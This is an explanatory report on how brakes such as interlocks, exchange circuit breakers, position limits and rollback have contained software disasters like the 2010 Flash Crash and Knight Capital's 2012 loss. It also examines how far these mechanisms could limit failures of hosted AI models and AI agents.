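# Containment mechanisms that limited past software disasters, and how far they apply to AI

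## What decides how large a software disaster becomes?

A software disaster is an event in which a faulty program kills people, ruins a company or shuts down a service that many people depend on. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gave several patients massive overdoses. In 2012, runaway software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost several hundred million dollars in under an hour. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Each of these failures would have done more damage if it had lasted longer. A *brake* is anything that limits the damage of a failure after it has begun, either by stopping the failure or by reducing the harm it does in the meantime. Examples include trading halts, loss limits, physical safety devices, orders that keep aircraft on the ground and staff who go back to pen and paper.

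### Prevention and containment

Prevention, such as testing, code review and operator training, makes a failure less likely to begin. Containment reduces the harm once a failure is under way. Chemical engineers use the term "protection layer" for both. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Protection layer* covers any device, system or human action that reduces the likelihood of a loss, its severity, or both. Injury research distinguishes the two more sharply. William Haddon sorted measures against injury by whether they act before, during or after the event. In the car-crash example in *A life course approach to injury prevention*, speed limits act before the crash and seatbelts during it.

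Aviation regulators make the same distinction in the bow-tie diagram. The "top event" is in the middle, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Creating BowTies* (2020) defines it as undesirable but recoverable. The left side shows causes and the controls that prevent the top event. The right side shows accident outcomes and the recovery controls that, after the top event, either stop those outcomes or make them less severe. *Bow Tie Methodology*, from Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority, gives engine failure as an example. The aircraft is in an unsafe state, but there is no accident yet, and the remaining controls can still prevent one if they work.

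What counts as a brake depends on where the analyst places the top event. For software, a sensible choice is the moment when the program first issues a wrong command, payment or answer in live use. An interlock, a device that makes a dangerous action impossible unless a safety condition holds, then counts as a brake even when it prevents all harm, because the software has already failed by the time it acts.

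Once the top event has happened, prevention can no longer help, and the size of the loss depends on the right-hand side of the diagram. Yearly averages hide this. Suppose a firm expects a $10 million failure once in ten years, an average of $1 million a year. Either better testing that halves the frequency or a better brake that halves the loss would reduce the average to $500,000. But if the firm has $8 million in reserve, a failure would still bankrupt it with better testing alone, while with the better brake it would lose $5 million and survive. A brake that cuts the event short comes too late, however, when one action does all the harm at once and nobody can reverse it, as with a lethal dose of radiation. In such cases only prevention or an interlock helps.

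### A formula for the damage

Once a failure has begun, its size is roughly the product of five quantities:

damage = units exposed × harmful actions per unit per hour × hours until stopped × harm per action × share that cannot be undone

The units exposed, or *exposure*, are the machines, accounts or people that the faulty system can reach before someone stops it. The second factor, the rate, counts only harmful actions, so a program that makes 500 payments an hour and gets one in fifty wrong has a rate of ten an hour. The duration starts at the first harmful action, which may be long before the first complaint. Harm can be measured in dollars, injuries or lost working hours, as long as each calculation uses only one measure. The last factor is how much of the harm is permanent, from 0 if people can repair all of it to 1 if they can repair none.

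Brown's *Know thy enemy* describes a close precedent for the formula above, which a team at Google uses to rank the risks to a customer's online service. The team adds the average time to detect a fault to the average time to repair it, then multiplies the sum by the number of times a year the fault is likely to occur and by the percentage of users affected. The result is the number of minutes lost per year. The formula above leaves out frequency, which belongs to prevention, and adds harm and reversibility, because a minute of wrong radiation doses is a far more serious loss than a minute without a photo album. Brown warns readers not to mistake concrete numbers for precise ones, and recommends estimates that are likely to be right to within a factor of ten. No one should expect much more precision from the formula above.

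A hypothetical chain of shops has 1,000 tills. A bad update makes each till overcharge ten customers an hour by $20, and head office needs four hours to stop it. The result is 40,000 wrong charges totalling $800,000. The chain can trace and refund half of the money, so $400,000 of damage remains. Halving any one of the number of tills, the hourly overcharge per till, the time needed to stop it, or the share of money not refunded would reduce the damage to $200,000.

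| Factor | In the example | Halved | Brakes that act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units exposed | 1,000 tills | 500 tills | A small number of machines in use; staged release, in which a small share of users gets an update first |
| Harmful actions per unit per hour | 10 overcharges | 5 overcharges | Interlock |
| Hours until stopped | 4 hours | 2 hours | Circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far; grounding, an order that takes every unit of one type out of service until it is shown to be safe |
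| Harm per action | $20 | $10 | A ceiling on the size of one transaction |
| Share that cannot be undone | One half | One quarter | Rollback, the return to an earlier version or the reversal of actions already taken |

Some factors can vary much more than others in practice, although they all matter equally in principle. A good interlock reduces the rate of the dangerous action to zero. The duration can range from seconds to days, and much of it may pass before anybody knows that something is wrong. *Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022) lists a typical risk in which a new release breaks a small set of requests, nobody notices for a day, and a rollback then quickly fixes the problem. Ordinary problems can make the delay longer. If log collection runs five minutes behind, every alarm that relies on those logs comes five minutes late, and in Sachto's example, a team swamped by noisy alerts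 loses another half hour.

A position limit is a ceiling on how much a trader, account or firm may hold or have on order. It caps the total, so it does not belong to any single row. The shops' equivalent would be a rule that freezes the tills once takings exceed a normal day's by $100,000. The overcharges add $200,000 an hour, so the tills would freeze after thirty minutes, even if nobody knew why the takings were high.

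The formula also assumes that exposure stays constant while the fault runs. If the bad update spreads from till to till, duration matters far more. For example, if it affects 100 tills in the first hour and that number doubles every hour, to 200, 400 and 800, the fault causes 1,500 till-hours of overcharging in four hours but only 300 in the first two. Stopping it after two hours instead of four would therefore prevent four-fifths of the damage.

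Stopping also has a cost, which the formula leaves out. Each faulty till does $100 of lasting damage an hour. If a closed till costs $150 an hour in lost sales, leaving the faulty one running is cheaper per hour, and a manager who works this out will hesitate to close it. Manual fallback means that people do the system's work by hand, usually more slowly, while it is down. With a cash box and paper receipts, the closed till might cost only $30 an hour, and the manager would no longer have this reason to hesitate. Manual fallback therefore reduces the harm of stopping, which makes people willing to stop sooner.

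### Five conditions for a working brake

A safeguard can be documented and still do nothing in an emergency. Chemical plants use layer of protection analysis to find out which of their safeguards would work. Dowell (2018), in *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, gives the method's memory aid: a safeguard must "Detect, Decide, Deflect", and it must be big, strong, fast and smart enough for the job. For software, there are five requirements. The failure must be visible. The safeguard must act faster than the damage grows, reach every copy of the faulty system, and work without depending on that system. There must also be a safe stopped state, meaning that people can switch the system off without serious harm.

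Dowell illustrates visibility with a dike, the wall around a storage tank that holds in a spill. Engineers typically size it to hold 110% of the largest tank's volume. If a drain valve leaks, the dike can contain the spill without anyone's help. If a pipeline keeps pumping into a full tank, the dike will eventually overflow unless someone sees the liquid and shuts the pipeline, and Dowell asks who will see it at night or in a snowstorm. Software brakes likewise need a *trigger*, a signal that sets them off, such as a price fall, a breached limit or a crash report. Unlike a crashed computer, a program that keeps running and produces plausible wrong answers may give no such signal. In *AI in SRE*, an account of how Google keeps its services running, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues concede that conventional monitoring catches only the kinds of failure that engineers already know about.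 To find the outages its monitoring missed, Google uses a tool that searches support tickets, forums and social media for complaints.

Once people know about a failure, how quickly they stop the harm depends on what they do. Sachto advises them to return to the previous version, or send traffic to an unaffected region, before they try to write a corrected program. This protects users while the cause remains. Automation shortens this step, but even an automatic switch to another region takes time to have an effect.

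One of Dowell's plant diagrams illustrates reach. A safety valve closes as designed, but gas flows round it through a bypass that someone left open. The software equivalent of the bypass is a copy that nobody switched off, such as one on a laptop that was offline or one run by a customer who stayed on the old version. Open-weight AI models, whose parameters the developer has published, are the extreme case, because anyone can run a copy and the developer cannot recall it.

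Independence is the condition that engineers most easily lose by accident. AIChE's *Independent protection layer* applies that term only to a safeguard that neither the initiating event nor any other safeguard can impair. If two independent barriers each fail once in 100 demands, they fail together once in 10,000. Leveson (2003) explains in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* that nuclear engineers get their very low accident probabilities this way, and justify the assumption of independence by building barriers that work on different physical principles. Leveson adds that replacing the physical devices with software invalidates the assumption. A common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate systems fail together, can raise the rate of joint failure to as much as one in 100. A power cut can be such a cause. Dowell points out that most automatic safety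 functions go to their safe position when the power fails, whereas an alarm needs power to sound.

A safe stopped state is not always available. Leveson notes that a nuclear plant can rely on shutdown as a primary safety measure, but an aircraft in flight often cannot. She also describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England, where the programmers had been told to make the computer respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving every control as it was. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, and the computer did as specified. But a catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the flow of cooling water had only begun to rise. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through the relief valve into the open air. No component had failed. Freezing the controls had seemed like a safe way to stop, and would have been at most other moments, but not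 when the reactor needed more cooling water.

### What AI changes

Many companies that use a large AI model use a *hosted model*, which the developer or a cloud company runs on its own servers. Customers' programs send requests to it over the network. Many copies of the model share the load, but they have the same parameters, so a fault in the parameters is present in every copy. A thousand businesses with programs of their own would rarely go wrong on the same morning, but they can if they all call one model. Hosting also lets the operator withdraw or replace the model for everyone from one place, though withdrawing it cuts off every customer, including any with no safe way to stop.

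When a model only writes text, a harmful action happens only if someone follows its advice. An AI agent is a model with access to tools, and it can take a series of actions, such as sending emails, changing a database or issuing refunds, without a person approving each one. Harm can then occur faster, because no person sets the pace. More of it may also be permanent, because switching the model off does not reverse what the agent has already done in other systems. Papapanagiotou and colleagues judge that in Google's own operations, a failure by an AI system can be far larger and spread far faster than a failure by a human operator.

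Their remedies correspond to factors in the formula. Strict rate limits limit the actions per hour, and a rule that people must be able to interrupt any action shortens the time. The tools that an agent calls must be unable to take down Google's live systems on their own, whoever calls them. To take a group of servers out of use, for example, an agent has to send the request to a separate control system, which checks that enough capacity would remain. This check is close to an interlock, but it is itself software, so Leveson's doubt about independence applies to it. Google's engineers are describing their own design, so their account is better evidence of what they fear than of how well the remedies work.

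Use of agents is growing mainly in large organisations. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Of the respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling up agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These figures are self-reported. They are also a poor guide to exposure, which depends on how many of those agents run on the same model.

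## How do exchange circuit breakers work, and could AI agents be given one?

An exchange circuit breaker works the same way whether a faulty program, a mistyped order like Citigroup's in 2022 or genuine bad news causes a price fall, so an exchange can stop the damage before anyone finds the cause. A similar mechanism would be useful for AI agents, because tracing an error in a large model may take much longer than the error takes to cause harm.

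### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell a further 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. At the worst point of this "Flash Crash", US shares had lost $862 billion in 20 minutes, according to Bloomberg data quoted by ForexLive (2010). The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

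The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades on CME Group's Chicago Mercantile Exchange. A fund manager had started a program to sell 75,000 contracts as a hedge. The program sold about 35,000 of them between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to a trade-press summary of the findings, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Over the same period, long-term investors who were selling sold about 80,000 contracts net, while those who were buying bought only about 50,000. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, passed contracts back and forth among themselves because there were too few long-term buyers.

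At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard, Stop Logic, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It acts when a chain of automatic orders could push the price outside a preset range. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased, more buyers had appeared, and the price stabilised and then rose. The pause stopped the fall but not the fund manager's program, which kept selling until 2:51 as the price rose.

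The exchange did not need to know the cause either, which remained in dispute. In its response to the regulators, CME Group (2010) objected that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling.

A single recovery after a pause is weak evidence that the pause worked, but the share market, which had no such pause, offers a rough comparison. According to CME Group, the E-mini and the equivalent shares fell almost in step until 2:45:28. The E-mini then stopped falling, while the shares kept going down. The timing supports CME Group's case, although the company was defending its own safeguard and the two markets differed in other ways.

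The share market did have brakes, but individual firms and exchanges applied them separately. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop when conditions looked abnormal. This protected each firm, but it also removed buyers just as sellers needed them. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* recounts that some orders then met "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers post without expecting anyone to trade at them. Shares changed hands for less than a penny or for as much as $100,000. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several shares, including Procter & Gamble and Accenture, but orders went to other exchanges, which acted like the open bypass around the safety valve in Dowell's plant diagram. CME Group records a trade in Accenture at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini pause.

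According to ForexLive, the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes for 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more for over five minutes, starting at 2:44 p.m. A circuit breaker that relied on those quotes might have acted on outdated prices.

After the crash, the exchanges also used rollback, cancelling more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices more than 60% away from a reference price. Many other bad trades stood. Cancellation can also make the next crash worse. A firm might buy a collapsing share at 65% below its reference price and immediately sell it at 50% below. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm owes shares it does not have. The regulators' staff heard such worries in interviews and wrote, in a passage reproduced in Misunderstood Finance (2010), that uncertainty about cancellation can make traders less willing to buy and sell. Exchanges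 can reduce this uncertainty by publishing exact cancellation rules in advance.

### What a pause does that continuous trading cannot

In continuous trading, an exchange matches each new order at once with the best order already waiting. Suppose buyers are waiting to buy 100 shares at $40 and 100 at $39, and the only lower bid is a stub quote at one cent. Someone sends an order to sell 300 shares at any price. The first hundred sell at $40, the second at $39 and the third at one cent, before a buyer who would have paid $38 can react.

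During a pause, the exchange lets people enter, change and cancel orders but doesn't match any of them. This gives the buyer at $38 time to appear. After a longer halt, the exchange reopens with an auction, which finds the single price at which the most shares can trade. CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* quotes the exchange's reasoning for a later version of the pause in futures, which is that a brief chance to revise orders helps to re-establish proper prices. Five seconds is enough time for programs and people already at their screens to respond, while fifteen minutes also lets a fund manager read the news, telephone clients and find cash.

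According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, the people who devised circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987 expected only that a pause in trading might keep prices from falling further than the news justified. They did not expect it to reverse the fall, and trading could resume at lower prices. A pause therefore helps only if somebody uses it to reach a different decision, because the fall will continue if every participant comes back with the same orders.

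### The rules after 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission approved the first single-stock circuit breakers on 10 June 2010, for shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes on every US exchange, so orders could no longer be sent to another exchange instead, as they had been in May. In September the commission extended the rule to shares in the Russell 1000 index and to some funds.

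Moise (2023) lists three problems with these halts: there were too many in large companies' shares, erroneous trades set some of them off, and the auctions at reopening worked poorly. In 2013 the exchanges began to replace the halts with price bands, under a plan called Limit Up–Limit Down. The exchanges now reject any trade outside a band around the share's recent average price, and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. A mistaken sale at one cent can no longer go through and set off a halt. The band works much like an interlock, with the pause as a backup.

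A separate rule stops trading across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. According to *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, all US share exchanges and the related futures exchanges halt together for ten minutes and then hold a five-minute auction.

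### The record since then

Market-wide halts are rare. The rule dates from 1988, and before 2020 trading had halted under it only once, on 27 October 1997. It halted four times in ten days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT who has looked at the trading data from those days, told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared the threshold. Prices were falling because the economic news was terrible, and he thinks the market would probably have coped without the halts.

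The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, reached a more favourable conclusion. In its *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, its chief executive said that the March 2020 halts had helped to relieve pressure on the market. The federation's members run these halts, so they have an interest in the answer. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine halts in six countries that month. They found that price movements accelerated sharply as prices neared the limit, but that most of the halts brought lower trading volume and a more stable market. Nobody can observe the same days without the halts, so the benefit remains uncertain.

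On 24 August 2015, single-stock pauses caused a different problem. Share prices dropped as the market opened, and the price bands triggered many separate pauses. Exchange-traded funds, whose own shares trade like any other, were affected most. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but with many of those shares paused, they could not tell what the fund was worth. Some funds sold for far less than the value of their holdings. Pausing one part of a connected system can cut off information that other parts need.

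China's market-wide circuit breaker took effect on 4 January 2016 and lasted four trading days. It halted trading briefly after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices fell through both levels on 4 and 7 January, and the authorities then withdrew the rule. Kim, Suardi and Zhao found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to calm the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to news and contributed to volatility. Chen argues that China needed a wider threshold than the American one because its share prices ordinarily vary more, but it chose a narrower one. The two levels were also close together, which left little room for prices to recover between the first halt and the closure.

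### The magnet effect

An expected halt affects trading before it starts. Suppose the index is down 6.5%, and a fund has to raise cash today to pay departing clients. Its manager would normally spread the sales over the afternoon. But trading will halt if the index is down 7%, and the manager may soon be unable to sell. So he sells now, which helps trigger the halt. Traders call this the *magnet effect*.

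*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, investors can't sell their shares during a halt, even if news arrives, so fewer of them want to be holding shares when one begins. The price has to fall until somebody else is willing to buy them. This pressure grows as the market nears the threshold for a halt. Prices swing more widely, large falls become more likely than large rises, and the chance of a halt increases faster and faster.

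The paper then tests these predictions on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Because halts are so rare, it measures how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the market approached a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility rose fastest close to the threshold. These results fit the model but cannot prove it on their own, because the market comes near a 7% fall only on days of very bad news, when prices would swing widely anyway.

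Circuit breakers can still be useful despite the magnet effect. They can leave investors better or worse off overall, according to an abstract of the paper in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). They do more harm where people trade mainly to share risk, because a halt stops them from doing so, and more good where people trade on irrational speculation. Chen advises keeping thresholds wide and looking for direct signs of disorderly trading as well as falling prices.

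Some traders also exploit published limits. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017) found in *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* that when rules capped how far a share could rise in one day, large investors pushed prices up to the cap and sold at a profit the next day.

### What exchanges have that most AI deployments lack

Shares trade on a limited number of exchanges, and since 2010 a halt on one has applied on all. Everyone accepts a share's price as the relevant number, and it changes within fractions of a second. The exchange has authority to stop trading without the traders' consent, and it does so in its own matching system, which does not depend on their programs. It can cancel a trade because it has a record of both parties and the money and shares usually have not yet moved. Stopping is reasonably safe because share markets close every night.

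Few AI deployments have all of this. Suppose three companies use agents that run on the same hosted model. One agent issues refunds, another edits customer records and the third answers patients' questions. The agents act in three separate computer systems, so no single place exists where somebody could hold back all their actions. The developer can cut off the model for all three at once, but it sees only requests and replies, and often cannot tell whether a refund was correct. Each company can check its own results but has no authority over the others. Some actions are also hard to reverse. Staff can restore a record from a backup, but a patient may already have acted on a wrong answer.

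Payments are an exception in some respects. In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, noted that technology firms, payment systems and merchants are working to let AI agents complete purchases without a person carrying out the final step (Breeden, 2026). A payment network could monitor the total that agents spend, hold suspicious payments and return some of the money. But Breeden said regulators and industry still have to settle questions including how to handle disputes and who is liable for erroneous payments. Until they do, it will be unclear who should bear the cost when a network holds a legitimate payment.

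### Halts for faulty AI traders

Breeden spoke at the European Central Bank's annual conference in Sintra, Portugal, where AI came up in almost every conversation, according to Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026). She said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If many agents respond to the same event in the same way, they could amplify a fall in the market. She therefore wants simulations to explore, among other things, whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". A kill switch here means a standing ability to shut a system down, which some current bills would require of AI developers. Breeden was calling for research and did not propose a rule.

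The existing market-wide halt already applies to a 7% fall caused by AI traders. To be useful, a special halt for AI would have to act earlier or more selectively. To act earlier, the exchange would need a sign of malfunction other than a falling price, as Chen recommends for ordinary halts. To act selectively, it would need each order to carry a label identifying the model that placed it. But blocking a faulty model would remove its purchases as well as its sales. On 6 May 2010, buyers disappeared when many firms' own safety limits took effect together. Blocking a model that many firms use could have the same effect.

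The simulations Breeden mentioned are at an early stage. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, launched *Project Logos* on 4 June 2026 with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The team plans to build an artificial financial market in which large language models manage portfolios, and to compare their decisions with those of managers that follow simple rules. The aims listed on a BIS poster include finding out what makes the models act alike, whether they amplify stress and how interventions change their behaviour. The BIS has promised a working prototype and a report, but the launch documents contain no results.

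A simulation with results already exists. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the European Central Bank (ECB) published without endorsing its views, had AI programs play investors in a mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose to withdraw early. Anyone who withdraws receives 1. Anyone who stays receives an amount that depends on W, the number who withdraw, and on θ, the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1:

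payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W)

The factor 1.25 reflects the loss the fund takes when it sells assets to pay people who leave. If θ is 0.6 and nobody withdraws, staying pays 1.2. If the other 29 investors withdraw, staying pays only about 0.79, so the last investor should leave too. Whatever the others do, withdrawing is best if θ is below 0.5, and staying is best if θ is above roughly 0.77. Between those values, each investor's best choice depends on what the others will do, as in a bank run.

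The team tested programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning, and a large language model, DeepSeek's R1. Each Q-learning program kept an estimate of the payoff from each choice. After every round, it updated the estimate for the choice it had just made, moving it a tenth of the way towards the latest result. Training lasted 500,000 rounds, and the team repeated it 25 times. R1 received the rules in a written prompt, with a separate request for each investor, and had no earlier rounds to learn from.

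The Q-learning programs and the copies of R1 both withdrew when the economy was weak and stayed when it was strong. In the middle range, the Q-learning programs all switched at the same level of θ, while some copies of R1 stayed and others withdrew. The copies had the same parameters and instructions but made different predictions about what the others would do. When the team gave each copy its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, their decisions became much more consistent.

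The team then added the risk of default. The fund now paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. R1's decisions hardly changed, but the Q-learning programs rushed to withdraw even when the economy was strong, which the team attributes to the "hot stove effect". At a θ of 0.8, for example, staying pays 1.6 on average if nobody leaves. Each default cuts a program's estimate of that payoff by a tenth, so five in a row reduce it from 1.6 to about 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from withdrawing. The program then withdraws and, except in occasional random trials, no longer stays long enough to learn that staying usually pays.

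The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), which summarizes the work, suggests that circuit breakers may be needed to curb withdrawals. The simulation did not include one, and its results give some reason to doubt that a simple pause would help. A Q-learning program that has learned to withdraw at a certain θ would still do so after a pause, unless θ had changed or someone had retrained the program. Language models might respond better if the pause brought them new information. In either case, a market also needs participants who do not run on the same program, since they are most likely to return with different orders.

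Other experiments disagree about how language models trade. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), the models kept prices close to the assets' underlying value, in a type of experiment where human traders often produce bubbles, and ended with more similar portfolios than people did. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that models reproduced familiar human biases but acted on their expectations far more consistently than human investors do. This could strengthen the magnet effect, because a model that expected a halt would be more likely than a person to sell before it. Neither result shows what would happen in a real market, where different models and people trade together.

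### What would set off a halt outside markets?

A market-wide circuit breaker needs one number that moves quickly when something goes wrong. Most other kinds of work have no such number, though people could monitor substitutes. The examples below are hypothetical.

| AI agent's task | Possible trigger | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing refunds | Refunds per hour far above normal | Many small errors within the normal total |
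| Editing software or records | An unusual number of deletions | Plausible but wrong edits |
| Screening job applications | A sudden change in the share rejected | Rejecting the wrong people at the usual rate |
| Answering medical questions | Clinicians correcting more answers than usual | Wrong answers that clinicians also believe |

Each of these triggers measures how much an agent does or how often people object, but none directly measures whether its work is right. They would catch an agent that suddenly issued ten times as many refunds, but could miss one that kept issuing the usual number to the wrong customers.

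For a model with many customers, combining their alarms might give a better signal. Suppose 1,000 businesses use the same model, and each business's alarm goes off by mistake in one hour out of 1,000. Halting the model after any single alarm would cause about one false halt an hour. If the false alarms were independent, ten or more would occur in the same hour only about once every nine million hours. Ten alarms in one hour would therefore be strong evidence of a common cause.

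Alarms going off at many shops at once would not show that the model was the cause. Many shops issue far more refunds than usual in the week after Christmas, which might set off all their alarms while the model was working correctly. Exchanges had the same problem in March 2020, when the trigger correctly detected a large fall but could not show whether anything was wrong with the market. The developer would also need customers to share their alarms, and an agreement in advance about who may halt the model and for how long.

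## How far do capital and position limits cap a loss?

A position limit restricts one firm, whereas an exchange halt stops everyone's trading in a share, including that of firms whose programs work properly. A control checks each order before it leaves the firm and rejects any that would take the firm over its limit. Capital, the money a firm would have left after paying all its debts, also limits the harm from a loss, but only by covering it.

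### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to Knight's router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router contained an old function, Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counting step earlier in the router's code without testing whether Power Peg would still stop.

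In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code used the same flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and no second person checked. Knight had spread the installation over several days, but the fault had little chance to show because the exchange's program had not begun.

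At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff did not generally read them. When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working count, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

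Staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Sachto recommends this kind of rollback, but here the previous version contained the fault, so those seven servers began to run Power Peg too.

In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million. In *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, Popper (2012) used the firm's first estimate to put the cost at about $10 million a minute.

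### A limit with nothing attached to it

The unwanted trades went into an internal account, the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily kept trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a position limit of $2 million, but the unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders, so the system kept sending them after the account exceeded it.

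Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working control would have triggered at the $2 million limit in less than a second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of its positions, which on $2 million would be $140,000. If the control had taken a minute to stop the router, the positions would have been about $150 million and the loss about $10 million. Both estimates are probably too high, because part of the loss came from Knight's own trading, which pushed prices up before the firm had to sell.

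Senior staff saw positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed positions but not limits, so they had to know the limits already. It raised no alarm, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not stop orders. The account also mixed trades from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones came from. Knight had no procedures for such an emergency, and the SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

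Knight's other limits had gaps too. Some trading groups had position limits that did not count orders still waiting to trade. Suppose a group with a $10 million limit holds $8 million of shares and sends five orders for $1 million each. A control that counts only current holdings would pass all five, and the group may end up with $13 million. Knight also capped the prices at which the router could trade, but the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, which included the 212. One trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, so Knight knew how to build such a control.

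### The market access rule

US law already required Knight to have automatic limits. The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. A broker must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total. It must also reject orders with an implausible price or size and apparent duplicates. The broker must control these financial checks itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

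The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the rule covers orders typed by a person or generated by a computer. The broker chooses its own thresholds but must be able to justify them and show how they meaningfully limit its exposure. If it uses separate control systems for different exchanges, it must coordinate them, because otherwise a firm could stay within its limit on each of ten exchanges and far exceed it in total.

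The rule had applied to Knight for about a year. In its compliance review, the firm had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule.

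The SEC's order suggests comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a simple control that Knight lacked. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to clients, reads the order as guidance for other brokers and notes that Knight also lacked a control that halts a system when it behaves abnormally.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading business had limits that rejected orders automatically, but $1.4 billion of unintended sales still got through. A trader who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value.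 Because a price feed was down, the software multiplied the number of units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected apart from the minus sign.

The order system then showed 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, with 18 visible at a time. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft, and the trader dismissed them all with one click, without scrolling down. A final window gave the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

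The FCA's figures make it possible to work out what each later stage stopped:

| What stopped the orders | Orders | Value | Share of the $444 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on each stock | 58 | $248 billion | 56% |
| Missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion | 2% |
| Automatic suspension after selling began | 242 | $163 billion | 37% |
| The trader, who cancelled the basket | 42 | $24.6 billion | 5.5% |
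| Nothing: shares sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion | 0.3% |

The amounts add up to $444 billion if the values for the suspended and cancelled orders leave out the $1.4 billion of shares already sold.

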